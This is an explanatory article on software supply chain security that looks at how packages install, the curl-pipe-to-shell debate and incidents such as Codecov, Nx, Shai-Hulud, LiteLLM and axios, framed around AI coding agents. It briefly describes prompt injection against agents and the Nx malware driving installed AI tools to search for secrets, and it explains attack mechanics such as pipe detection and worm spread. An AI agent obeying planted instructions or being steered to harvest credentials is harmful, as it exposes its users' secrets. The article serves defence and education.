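# What decades of unreviewed software installation teach about delegating trust to AI agents

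## What does it mean to run software that nobody has read?

Software supply chain security is the study of how code gets from the people who write it to the people who run it, and how attackers interfere along the way. The field exists because people run far more code than they read. For decades programmers have copied installation commands from web pages, downloaded free components from public servers and let their machines fetch updates. Recently they have begun to hand this work to AI coding agents, which are language models that run shell commands, edit files and install software to complete a task. The agents download from the same public servers, and nobody reads much of the code they run. The long record of people installing code on trust is therefore some of the best evidence of which protections work when nobody has read the code.

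### One install command, step by step

A programmer building a website in JavaScript might want to use Express, a popular free framework for web servers. Express is a package, which is a named, versioned bundle of code that other software can install and use. To install it, the programmer enters `npm install express` in a shell, a window that accepts typed commands. npm is both the program that carries out this command and the registry it contacts, a public server where authors publish packages and anyone can download them. Python's equivalent registry is PyPI.

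npm first looks up the package's name. Whoever first published a package called "express" became its first maintainer, a person who can publish new versions, and could appoint others. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) reported that publishing a package took only an account on the npm website and one command. The registry did not require a link to a public copy of the source code. If the programmer misspells the name, npm fetches whatever package has the misspelt name.

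The command did not specify a version, so the program chooses one. According to npm's documentation, it takes the version tagged "latest", or the newest compatible version if "latest" does not work with the machine's copy of Node.js (the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser). By default there is no minimum age, so the program can install a version that a maintainer published a minute ago.

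Express needs other packages to work. These dependencies have dependencies of their own, called transitive because they arrive only through another package. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 47 packages that Express depends on in all. npm has to choose a version of each one, and packages usually specify a range of acceptable versions instead of a single number. A stranger who maintains a package several levels down can therefore publish a new release that ends up on the programmer's machine, even though neither the programmer nor the Express maintainers have changed anything.

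The program then downloads the files and checks each against a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The protection this gives depends on where the hash came from. *Secure installs*, part of the documentation for the Python installer pip, warns that a hash from the same server as the file guards against a corrupted download but isn't a useful defense against tampering. Anyone who can swap the file on the server can presumably swap the hash too.

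A lockfile partly repairs this by recording the exact version and hash of every dependency. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, npm's lockfile also lists the address of each download and flags any package with an install script. A colleague who installs the project from that lockfile next month will get the same files or an error. But the first install has no earlier record to compare with, and if it fetched a malicious version, later installs from the lockfile will use that version too.

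An install script is code in a package that runs during installation, before anyone uses the package. Its legitimate use is mostly to compile parts that have to match the machine. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, npm passes the script's command line to the system's shell, so the script can start any kind of program, in any language. For most of npm's history, install scripts ran automatically for every package in the dependency tree. Since version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, dependencies' scripts run only if the user allows them.

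When the programmer finally starts the website, it loads Express, which loads its own dependencies, and loading a package means running it. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* explains that any statement at the top level of a package's file runs as soon as the file is loaded, even if the program never uses the package again. The Node.js threat model treats everything from the npm registry as trusted code, which "inherits all the privileges of the execution user". A package that formats dates can therefore read the programmer's private keys and send them to a server abroad, unless somebody has set up a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, credentials and network addresses a program can reach.

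### Where an AI coding agent comes in

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program that sends it the user's task and a description of some tools, usually including the shell. When the model's output contains a command in the agreed format, the program runs it on the machine and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another command.

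Depending on the settings, the program asks a person to approve each command, approves some kinds by itself, or never asks. The commands normally run with the rights of the account that started the agent, which is often the programmer's own. So an agent that issues `npm install express` sets off the same steps described above, but it differs from a programmer in how it chooses the command and the package name. Its choice depends on text it has read while working, such as web pages and error messages. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text for the agent to follow.

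Such tools are already widely used. *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), by the software auditing firm Black Duck, reports that 67% of organisations use AI coding assistants, a category broader than agents, and that 71% of companies that forbid these assistants acknowledge that their developers use them anyway.

### How much code there is to read

Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten package ecosystems. The averages for five of them were:

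| Ecosystem | Direct dependencies | Transitive dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 |
| Maven Central (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 |
| crates.io (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| CocoaPods (Apple platforms) | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Projects within each ecosystem vary widely, so these figures are a weak basis for predicting any single project. They do show that the list of packages a programmer writes down can be a poor guide to what gets installed. Arafat divided the number of transitive dependencies in each project by the number of direct ones, and the ratio averaged 24.7 for Java.

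Commercial software is larger still. Black Duck audited 947 codebases between November 2024 and October 2025, many of them because the owner was up for sale, and found open-source code in 98%. The average application had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier. Black Duck sells tools for managing this problem and its customers are not a random sample, but reading everything would be impractical even if the true figure were many times smaller. Even a complete list of components is hard to get. The auditors found 84% of them through package listings and had to find the rest by other means, such as matching fragments that developers had pasted in.

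In data that ran to April 2018, Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The most useful count for Python is in *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026), which covers 39 common libraries, mostly modest utilities such as file parsers and web clients, and everything that came with them. The total was 88 packages under 128 maintainer accounts, with 1,458,711 lines of code. At a generous 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,900 hours to read it, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, and new versions would keep coming out in the meantime.

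Few programmers try to read the outside code their software depends on. Only 24% of the Rust developers surveyed in *Trusting code in the wild* (2024) reviewed their dependencies, and respondents said that reviewing every change was infeasible.

### Thompson's argument that reading is not enough

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), that even someone who had read every line of their software's source code could be running a backdoor. His argument depends on the compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into a binary, which the machine executes and people for practical purposes cannot read.

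Thompson built the attack from the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can be written, and it can also contain and reproduce any amount of extra material.

He then pointed out that the C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose its programmers want C to accept a new symbol, `\v`, for the vertical tab character, whose number is 11. The existing compiler rejects the symbol, so they first write the number 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. The installed compiler translates `\v` correctly, so they can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number is now only in the binary, and each later version gets it from the version that compiled it.

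A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted a secret password as well as the real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change, a self-reproducing program that recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both changes again. Once he had compiled the altered source and installed the binary, he could restore the clean source, and every compiler built from it would still contain both changes and add the backdoor to every login program it compiled. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code, and that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

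Thompson did implement the attack. For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained the original code from him and ran it on an emulated Unix system. The code, dated June 1975, is 99 lines plus a 20-line script. Thompson had once let another group of Unix developers copy the altered compiler to see whether they would notice. They realised something was wrong only because a bug made the compiler grow as it recompiled itself.

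Diverse double-compiling, a defence that Cox describes, weakens the strongest version of Thompson's claim, that nobody can trust code they did not entirely create themselves. The test needs a suspect compiler A, its source code, and an unrelated compiler B. The tester first compiles A's source with B, which produces a new compiler without using A. The tester then compiles A's source twice more, once with A and once with the new compiler. If A has no hidden backdoor, A and the new compiler should behave identically, so their outputs should match bit for bit. A match shows that A inserts nothing into itself, which reading the source could not show. The exception is if A and B carry the same backdoor, which is unlikely if they have independent origins.

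Cox also doubts that attackers need anything so elaborate. He writes that almost no one checks the code they download, and that there are far easier ways in. Yet he finds far fewer disasters than this behaviour would suggest, and he does not claim to know exactly why.

### Four questions and four tests

Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software than to trust a statement about the software. Those are different kinds of trust, and arguments about installing code often go wrong by treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Four questions are worth keeping apart:

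- Who made it? A signature addresses this. It is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key approved a certain file.
- Did it arrive unaltered? A hash settles this, provided that it came from somewhere the attacker does not control. A valid signature settles it too, from the moment of signing onwards.
- What does it do? Only examining the code or watching it run bears on this, and Thompson showed how far an examination of the source can mislead.
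- What can it reach? That depends on the machine and on any sandbox around the program, whoever wrote the code.

A criminal can sign a password-stealing program with their own key, or with one stolen from a respected maintainer, and deliver it intact. In both cases the signature is valid and the hash matches. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) explains that what a signature shows about authorship also depends on who signs. If the maintainer signs, a user can verify that the package is the one the maintainer approved, but if the registry signs on the maintainer's behalf, the user cannot detect a change made while the registry was handling the file.

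A mechanism may work perfectly in theory and protect nobody in practice. Judging one takes four tests, and the simplest is whether maintainers, registries or users have adopted it. Counting adoption is not quite enough, though. Schorlemmer and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a registry where 90% of the files have signatures but only 10% of those signatures have a public key that anyone can find, so users can't verify the rest.

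Evidence about a package, such as a signature, gives protection during installation only if the installer verifies it and refuses the package when verification fails. An unchecked signature may still help investigators afterwards.

The test of effect is whether the mechanism stopped real attacks. This test is the hardest to settle, because attacks that fail early often leave no public trace and attacks that never happened leave none. Known incidents are better evidence, because one can check whether the mechanism was in place and what it did.

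Finally, people who make money from malicious packages adapt to new defences, and some defences are easy to get around. When npm stopped running install scripts by default, for example, an attacker could move the same code into a file that runs as soon as the package loads. A defence that attackers can get around may still be worth having if doing so takes them time or gives others a chance to notice the code before it runs.

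## Is piping a web script into a shell worse than other ways of installing software?

Many projects skip the registry and ask people to install their software with a command like `curl address | sh`. The program curl downloads whatever is at a web address, and the vertical bar, called a pipe, passes it to a shell, `sh`, which runs the text as a list of commands. Ferdinand, in *Why `curl | bash` is a dangerous bad habit*, explains that the shell can start running commands before the whole script has arrived. Some projects add `sudo`, which gives the script administrator rights over the whole machine.

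Piping a web script into a shell is not much riskier than running an installer downloaded from the same website, but it lacks several protections that a registry can offer. Critics who have called it malpractice and defenders who say it is no worse than the alternatives therefore both have a point.

### Why projects use it

In *Is curl|bash insecure?*, Varda (2015) defended piping a web script into a shell on behalf of Sandstorm, a startup whose software ran web apps in sandboxes. With its own install script, the company could change things faster than if it had to maintain and test half a dozen package formats for different versions of Linux. The popular programming tools Homebrew, Bun and nvm have also been installed this way.

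The makers of AI coding agents also tell users to install software by piping a web script into a shell. Anthropic's *Advanced setup* labels this the recommended way to install Claude Code. OpenAI lists it first for its Codex agent, ahead of npm, and Cursor's *Installation* page shows no other method for Mac and Linux. Agents with shell access can also run such commands themselves, a risk that Monperrus (2026) raises in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*. These examples show that the method is respectable, but not how common it is. A systematic count of the projects that use it is hard to find.

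### Interception and interrupted downloads

Someone who controls part of the network could replace the script on its way to the user. Plain HTTP does nothing to prevent this, and Atomic Object's *The Security Spectrum of curl* calls using it by far the most irresponsible way to pipe a script into a shell. HTTPS largely prevents this kind of attack. By default, curl checks that the server has a valid certificate for the domain in the address and rejects data altered in transit. Tournoij, a programmer who defends piping scripts into a shell, looked at the installers for oh-my-zsh, calibre, Docker, Yarn and Rust, and all five used HTTPS.

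HTTPS does not stop a server from sending a malicious script. It also doesn't guarantee that the script comes from the domain shown in the command, because many install commands tell curl to follow redirects. If the real site has a page that redirects to any address given in its URL, an attacker can write a command whose URL starts with the real domain but that fetches a script from another site.

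A dropped connection can do damage without any attacker. *Hold a Healthy Sense of Caution*, a programmer's blog post, gives the deliberately contrived example of a script containing the command `chmod -R 777 /specific/directory`, which opens one directory to every user of the machine. If the download stops just after the first slash, the shell runs `chmod -R 777 /` and opens the whole filesystem to them.

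The fix is to put all the commands inside a function and call that function on the last line. A shell has to read a function's whole definition before it can run any of it, so a script that breaks off partway does nothing. All five installers that Tournoij examined already did this.

### One script for the browser, another for the shell

A server can send a harmless script to browsers and a malicious one to curl, because a request for a web page normally includes the name of the program that made it. Someone who checks the script in a browser first may therefore not see the version that curl will download. The obvious alternative is to run curl without the pipe and read the output.

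In April 2016 a programmer who signs as Phil published code showing that a server can distinguish even these two cases. Both requests come from curl and look identical. What differs is how quickly the user's machine accepts the data:

1. The server sends the start of a script, with a command near the top that makes a shell wait, such as `sleep 2`. It then sends a large amount of padding.
2. If curl is only printing or saving the text, nothing executes the `sleep` command and the padding arrives without a pause.
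3. If a shell is running the script, it stops reading for two seconds. The pipe can hold only a limited amount of data, so it fills up and curl has to stop accepting more. The network buffers then fill as well, and the server finds that it cannot send.
4. The server measures the delay and chooses the rest of the script accordingly.

Phil's code sends 16 blocks of padding and infers that the script is being piped into a shell if one gap exceeds two seconds while the others are nearly even. HTTPS makes no difference, since the server measures the gaps. In a similar demonstration Ferdinand built on a single machine, the longest delay was about 0.01 seconds when curl printed the script and 1.98 seconds when it piped the script into a shell.

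Saving the script to a file, reading it and then running that same file avoids this, but the reader can still miss something. *s/party/hack like it's 1999* (Wilk, 2016) presents a short program whose code, when viewed in the common text viewer `less`, appeared only to print a greeting. Invisible backspace characters hid the rest of the code, which drew a cow.

Tournoij replies that anyone about to run a company's software already trusts the company, which has no need for tricks like these. That is a fair point about the company, but an attacker who has taken over its server has a reason to use them, because sending a harmless script to anyone who inspects it would delay discovery.

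### The Codecov compromise

The best-documented attack on such a script, Codecov's Bash Uploader, did not need that disguise. Codecov's service measures how much of a program its tests run. Customers ran the script on their continuous integration servers, which automatically build and test each change to a project. These servers often hold passwords and access keys in environment variables, named values that any program running there can read.

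Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* traces the attack to a key left inside a Docker image, a bundle of software that Codecov had published for customers running the service themselves. The attacker extracted the key and used it to change the script in Codecov's cloud storage. From then on, Codecov's real address delivered the altered version.

The one-line change sent the address of the customer's code repository and every environment variable to a server the attacker controlled, according to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021). The line ran silently, timed out after half a second and ignored any error, so the customer's build would continue as usual. The attacker altered the script during 108 separate periods from 31 January to 1 April 2021.

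Anyone who ran the script during one of those windows, directly or through three related Codecov tools that relied on it, may have exposed their credentials to the attacker, along with whatever those credentials gave access to. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attacker took a limited number of email addresses from one victim, the communications company Twilio.

The attack ended when a customer computed the hash of the downloaded script and found that it did not match the one Codecov published on GitHub. The check worked because the attacker had changed the script in cloud storage but not the hash on GitHub. Pip's documentation calls for this separation between file and hash. Codecov fixed the script the same day and notified customers two weeks later.

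Checking the hash did reveal the attack, but it took two months for somebody to check it. Codecov admitted that it had not properly documented how to do so. After the attack became public, Stinner (2021) pointed out in *Code coverage on the CI* that even the Python project had been running the script unchecked.

HTTPS did not help, because the script really did come from Codecov. Reading the script would have been a poor defence too. The malicious line was number 525, and someone who read a clean copy in the morning could have run an altered one in the afternoon. The underlying weakness was that customers' systems downloaded the current script for each run. Saving it to a file first would not have helped anyone who then ran it unchecked, but a customer who kept using a copy saved before 31 January would have been safe.

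### Fake install pages and pasted commands

An attacker can also persuade people to paste a different command, without compromising the real server. Security companies call this ClickFix because the page or message often presents the command as the fix for some problem. Wardle (2026) explains in *No Paste for You!* that the attack needs no software flaw and gets past Gatekeeper and notarization, the checks macOS applies to downloaded apps.

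Microsoft reported in 2025 that 28% of the breaches its incident response team investigated began with phishing or other social engineering, compared with 18% that began with unpatched web systems. It added that attackers were using ClickFix heavily. According to summaries of that year's report, 47% of the notifications from Defender Experts, a Microsoft team that looks for intrusions on customers' systems, involved ClickFix. Microsoft (2026) still lists ClickFix-style deception among the entry methods that attackers exploit heavily. These figures show that pasted commands are a major route for attackers, but not how often the bait is a programming tool, because none of them separates fake install pages from other lures such as fake error messages.

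*I Googled 'Claude Code Install' and Nearly Lost Everything* is a programmer's first-hand account of one such page. The top search result was an advertisement that led to a copy of Anthropic's website with a familiar-looking install command. The command disguised its web address by swapping characters, switched off curl's certificate check and piped the result into a shell. The programmer knew exactly what `curl | sh` does but still pasted the command and began typing a password when prompted, then grew suspicious and cancelled. By then the script had been running with the programmer's ordinary rights and could have read any file that account could. This is a single case, and the description of the malware relies largely on an AI model's analysis.

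Genuine install instructions involve the same action as fraudulent ones. Anthropic tells readers of its guide for people who have never used a terminal to copy the line, paste it and press Enter. A beginner has little besides the page's address to tell such instructions from a fraud.

The genuine page can also be a weak point. *The curl | sh install line is a supply-chain decision*, a June 2026 blog post, observes that many install pages load advertising and analytics code from other companies. Anyone who compromises one of those companies could rewrite the command on the page, or leave the visible text alone and change what gets copied. Tournoij had earlier found no real attack that used hidden text this way.

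In macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, Apple added a warning to counter pasted-command fraud, headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked" (MacRumors, *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands*, 2026). According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, the warning appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command copied from a website, chat agent, messaging app or email app. They can still choose "Paste Anyway". A separate alert blocks commands and scripts that contain known malware.

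*macOS Tahoe 26.4*, a technical note on the feature, says the first warning does not depend on what the command contains. This is consistent with what Wardle found when he examined the software. To get a paste approved, macOS sends its malware service a request that identifies the source and destination apps.

This design should catch new malware that no scanner recognises, but it has two drawbacks. Programmers use Terminal regularly, so the victim of the fake Claude Code page would probably not have seen the warning. A beginner who copies Anthropic's real command presumably sees the same warning as one who copies a fake, and has to override it to continue. Apple advises users not to paste a command unless they are certain what it does and where it came from, but few beginners can judge what a command does.

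### Compared with an installer from the same site

Defenders of the pipe argue that the usual alternatives are no easier to inspect. Varda argues that traditional Unix software gets all the rights of whoever runs it, however it was installed, and that the pipe only makes this obvious. Firefox and Chrome also offered HTTPS downloads as their main method of installation, and few people objected. Tournoij compares the pipe with compiling downloaded source code, which can involve tens of thousands of lines of automatically generated script that nobody audits.

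Piping a web script into a shell is no worse than running an installer binary, since the script is at least readable text. The script often downloads a binary, so even someone who reads every line of it hasn't examined the program they are installing.

But a downloaded installer is a file that the user can hash, scan or keep, and the operating system may check it too. Anthropic signs its Claude Code binaries for macOS and Windows but not the individual Linux binaries, and Apple notarizes the macOS version. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest on Linux, where a download from the same site often gets no automatic check either.

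Anthropic publishes a signed list of hashes for every binary, including those for Linux. A user can check an installed copy against it, but the list doesn't cover the install script, which has already run by then. Varda accepted that the lack of signatures was the better objection to piping a script into a shell. On the day he published his defence, Sandstorm began letting users verify its installer with its developers' keys, and he noted that users had to get those keys from somewhere other than Sandstorm's own server.

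### Compared with a registry

Tournoij himself recommends a package where one is available, for its checksums, signing and auditing. The first drawback of piping is that the user gets whatever script is at the address at that moment, whereas a lockfile specifies the exact files. Anthropic's installer accepts a version number, but this fixes only the version of Claude Code, not the install script. Claude Code then updates itself in the background unless the user turns this off.

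Piping a script into a shell also leaves no good record of what ran. The command may stay in the shell's history, but the script normally isn't saved, and downloading it again may produce a different one. That makes it hard for an investigator to establish what happened, or for a user to find and undo every change the script made.

Finally, a website can easily send each visitor something different. The address in the fake Claude Code command ended in a 64-character string that probably identified the victim. People who install the same version of a package from a registry normally receive the same file, and their lockfiles can reveal a difference. If one of them finds malicious code in it, the discovery applies to everyone who has that version. But this helps only if somebody looks, and a public registry also lets strangers publish, which a company's own website does not.

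## How have package registries been attacked, and how much harm was done?

Anyone can publish to a public registry, so the simplest attack is to upload a malicious package and hope that people install it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on PyPI still arrives this way. The attacks with the widest reach have put malicious code into packages that people already used. Since August 2025, attackers have repeatedly done this to packages with millions of weekly downloads. Most of the malicious versions were online only a few hours, and the known losses are far smaller than one would expect from the download figures. But many of these attacks steal passwords and keys, which makes the full harm hard to trace.

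### The main ways in

Typosquatting is the use of a name that people might mistake for a familiar one. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) analyzes a PyPI package called ethereim, whose name is one letter away from that of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Its install script checked whether the machine ran Windows, then decrypted hidden code that downloaded and ran more code from the attacker's server. In March 2024, attackers uploaded so many packages with look-alike names that PyPI temporarily stopped accepting new packages.

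Dependency confusion works even if nobody mistypes a package name. Many companies keep private packages on an internal registry, but their installers may also check the public one. If both registries have a package of the same name, the installer may pick whichever has the higher version number. In *Dependency Confusion* (2021), the security researcher Alex Birsan described collecting private package names from files that companies had accidentally made public. He then used those names to publish harmless packages that reported where they were running. Reports came back from inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, all of which had agreed to this kind of testing.

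An attacker can also take over a maintainer's account. This happened in October 2021 to Faisal Salman, who maintained ua-parser-js, a package that identifies a website visitor's browser and had more than seven million downloads a week. The attacker published three versions that mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines and, on Windows, also stole passwords. These versions were online for about four hours. Salman noticed something was wrong when spam flooded his inbox, which he suspected was meant to distract him.

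Sometimes a package's owner does the damage. In January 2022 Marak Squires, who had complained about large companies using his work for free, sabotaged two of his own npm packages. He published a version of colors, which colours text in a terminal, that printed gibberish in an endless loop, and he removed the working code from faker, which generates test data. Programs that depended on them broke. Squires published the new versions from his own account, so checking who had published them would not have exposed the sabotage.

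Other attackers gained maintainer rights by offering to help, as with event-stream in 2018 and the compression tool xz in 2024. Some tampered with the machines that build the software, as at the company SolarWinds.

A worm can turn one stolen account into many. Shai-Hulud first spread through npm in September 2025, and Expel's *Stories from the SOC* describes how a later version copied itself. When someone installed an infected package, the malware searched for npm tokens, which let a program publish without a password. It looked up the person's other packages in the registry, downloaded them, added its own files, raised the version numbers and published the results. Any maintainer who installed one of those packages could spread the worm further without further action by the attacker.

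### How far one package can reach

In March 2016, the removal of one small package, left-pad, from npm left thousands of projects impossible to install or build, though no malware was involved. The package was 11 lines of code that added spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text. Its author, Azer Koçulu, removed it and more than 250 of his other packages after the registry gave the name of one of them, kik, to a messaging company. The affected projects included Babel, a tool that many other JavaScript projects rely on. Another programmer published an identical replacement within about ten minutes, but many projects required the exact version that had been removed. npm restored that version after about two and a half hours.

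This overstates what an attacker could have done with left-pad. A project that requires one exact version breaks if that version disappears, but it doesn't install a malicious new one.

Zimmermann and colleagues counted how many other packages depend on each npm package, directly or transitively. In their 2018 data, some popular packages each had more than 100,000 dependents, and 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages. A very small number of accounts could together have reached most of the registry. These figures are upper limits, because lockfiles delay new versions and many npm packages have hardly any users. They still help explain why an attacker might spend weeks deceiving a single maintainer.

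### Nx, August 2025

Nx, a tool for building large software projects, is installed about six million times a week. Its source code is on GitHub, a website where anyone can propose changes to a public project. Strumpflohner, writing for Nx in *S1ngularity*, explains that an automatic check of the titles of proposed changes passed each title to a shell without removing commands from it. An attacker submitted a change whose title contained commands, and GitHub's servers ran them.

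The check also had more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the extra permissions to start Nx's publishing process with an altered script that sent out the project's npm token. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the flaw to 21 August, five days before the attacker used the token to publish malicious versions.

Their install script searched the victim's machine for keys, tokens and other secrets. It also tried to use AI tools already installed there, such as Claude and Gemini. These tools can often read files and run commands, so malware that can start one can describe a search in plain English instead of carrying all the code for it. Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, calls this a first for supply chain attacks. Strumpflohner says only that the malware tried to use the AI tools, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

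The malware uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository. The malicious versions were online for about four hours by Nx's count and slightly longer by Schneider's. Members of the public noticed and alerted the company.

After the packages were removed, the attackers still had the stolen credentials and used them to make at least 6,700 private repositories public, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*. Safety found 2,800 exposed repositories in a single search. Most of those it saw belonged to individual developers, and some belonged to companies and universities.

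### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

McCarty (2025), in *"Shai-Hulud" NPM attack runs malicious GitHub Action*, counted 187 packages in the worm's first wave and credited Daniel Pereira with noticing it. Trend Micro traced the September attacks to the phishing of a maintainer, but it treated the worm and a separate cryptocurrency theft that month as one attack, so how the worm started is less certain. Infected accounts kept publishing new versions, so there is no single figure for how long the worm was online.

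The worm copied itself and also published its victims' secrets unencrypted on GitHub, as Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* explains, so other criminals could use the secrets too.

The second wave came on 24 November. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, noticed a cluster of alerts that at first looked like false alarms. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025) counted 425 affected packages, with a combined 132 million downloads a month.

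The clearest financial loss was at Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency. Chofield reports in *Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attack* that attackers used the company's leaked GitHub tokens to tamper with its product. Trust Wallet said about $8.5 million was stolen from its customers.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Attackers reached it through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated builds. A criminal group known as TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy, and the altered scanner exposed the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

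On 24 March the attackers used the token to publish two malicious versions, which collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys used to log in to other machines. Three days later they did the same to telnyx, a package for phone services.

InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, a bug in the malware helped expose the attack, because the malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed otherwise, which is plausible but impossible to check.

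PyPI says the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, but it tells anyone who installed the package during a period of more than five hours to check their machine. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI ran the server and published a timeline. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

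### axios, March 2026

A week later an attacker compromised axios, which JavaScript programs use to send web requests. The package had more than 100 million downloads a week and 174,000 dependent packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise*.

The attacker had spent about two weeks targeting Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4]*, reproduces Saayman's account. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, channels sharing its posts, and what looked like staff profiles. They then held a video call, apparently with several people on it. During the call, a message said that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it had to do with the call software. It was a remote access trojan,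 a program that lets someone else control the machine, and it gave the attacker his npm credentials, although he had two-factor authentication turned on.

The malicious versions of axios added one dependency, plain-crypto-js, and left axios itself almost unchanged. The attacker had created plain-crypto-js the day before, under a name resembling the genuine crypto-js. Its install script downloaded a remote access trojan for macOS, Windows or Linux. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) found that the script then deleted itself and replaced the package's description with a clean one, so anyone inspecting the folder afterwards would see no sign of the script.

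An automated scanner from the company Socket flagged the malicious package within six minutes, according to monkfrom.earth's *axios npm supply chain attack*. The attacker used Saayman's account to delete warnings that people posted on the project's GitHub page. A second maintainer had fewer rights than the compromised account and couldn't lock it out, so he contacted npm, which removed the versions about three hours after the first one appeared.

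In one confirmed case, an automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version, according to the company's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to the certificate that identifies those apps as OpenAI's. The company concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, but replaced it and told everyone using its Mac apps to update. It had to revoke its certificates again after the TanStack attack in May.

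### The attacks Amazon attributed to North Korea

Google attributed the axios attack to a North Korean group that hacks for money. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* linked, with medium confidence, the same group to three other npm packages.

The earliest was typo-crypto, in March 2025. One of its files looked like the popular package core-js and did nothing harmful until it received an input beginning with 0098273, when it downloaded more malware. Few people downloaded the package, and Amazon thinks the group was testing its methods.

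In September 2025 a phishing email gave an attacker access to the account of Josh Junon, who maintained debug and chalk, two packages that help programmers print diagnostic messages and coloured text. According to Huntress, the attacker added code targeting cryptocurrency transactions to 18 packages. AWS cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. But Security Alliance, a group that investigates cryptocurrency crime, could initially trace less than $50 in stolen money.

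Amazon bases the attribution on the attackers' servers, techniques and reused code. The servers and code are stronger evidence because unrelated attackers also commonly use some of the techniques, such as malicious install scripts. The post lists such technical details only for typo-crypto, so outsiders can't easily check the link to debug and chalk.

Microsoft has since attributed a June 2026 attack on Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, to the same group (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*). The LiteLLM attack seems to have been separate. Datadog compared the techniques used in the axios attack with TeamPCP's and judged with reasonable confidence that the two campaigns were unrelated, though Schneider groups them together.

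### Later attacks in 2026

Attackers kept getting in by the same few methods for the rest of the year. Schneider's chronology covers April to June. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated the attack on Red Hat. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) covers the August wave. LiteLLM (2026) published reports on the May wave, which did not affect it, and on a second attack on its own package.

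| Date | Target | Entry point | Extent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | xinference (PyPI) | Unclear | 3 versions, withdrawn within hours of the first user report | Schneider |
| 11 May | TanStack and others (mostly npm) | TanStack's release process | More than 170 npm packages and 2 on PyPI | LiteLLM |
| 19 May | durabletask, a Microsoft package (PyPI) | Probably a stolen token or account | 3 versions, withdrawn in about two hours | Schneider |
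| 1 June | Red Hat's cloud packages (npm) | An employee's GitHub account | At least 32 packages | Unit 42 |
| 4 August | keyv, flat-cache and others (npm) | A maintainer's GitHub account | Hundreds of packages | Underhill |
| 21 October | LiteLLM (PyPI) | LiteLLM's release process | 1 version on PyPI, plus Docker images | LiteLLM |

Attackers became harder to identify during this period. The xinference malware contained a line crediting TeamPCP, but the group denied involvement and blamed an imitator. Akamai reported that what appeared to be Shai-Hulud's source code turned up on GitHub the day after the May attack, so other criminals could adapt it.

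LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March. In October that same process built, signed and published the malicious version.

### Downloads, installs and victims

Reports of an attack often lead with the package's normal weekly downloads, which are a poor measure of the harm. At 100 million downloads a week, axios would average about 1.8 million in the three hours of the attack. That number includes every version, and projects with a lockfile would have kept installing an older one.

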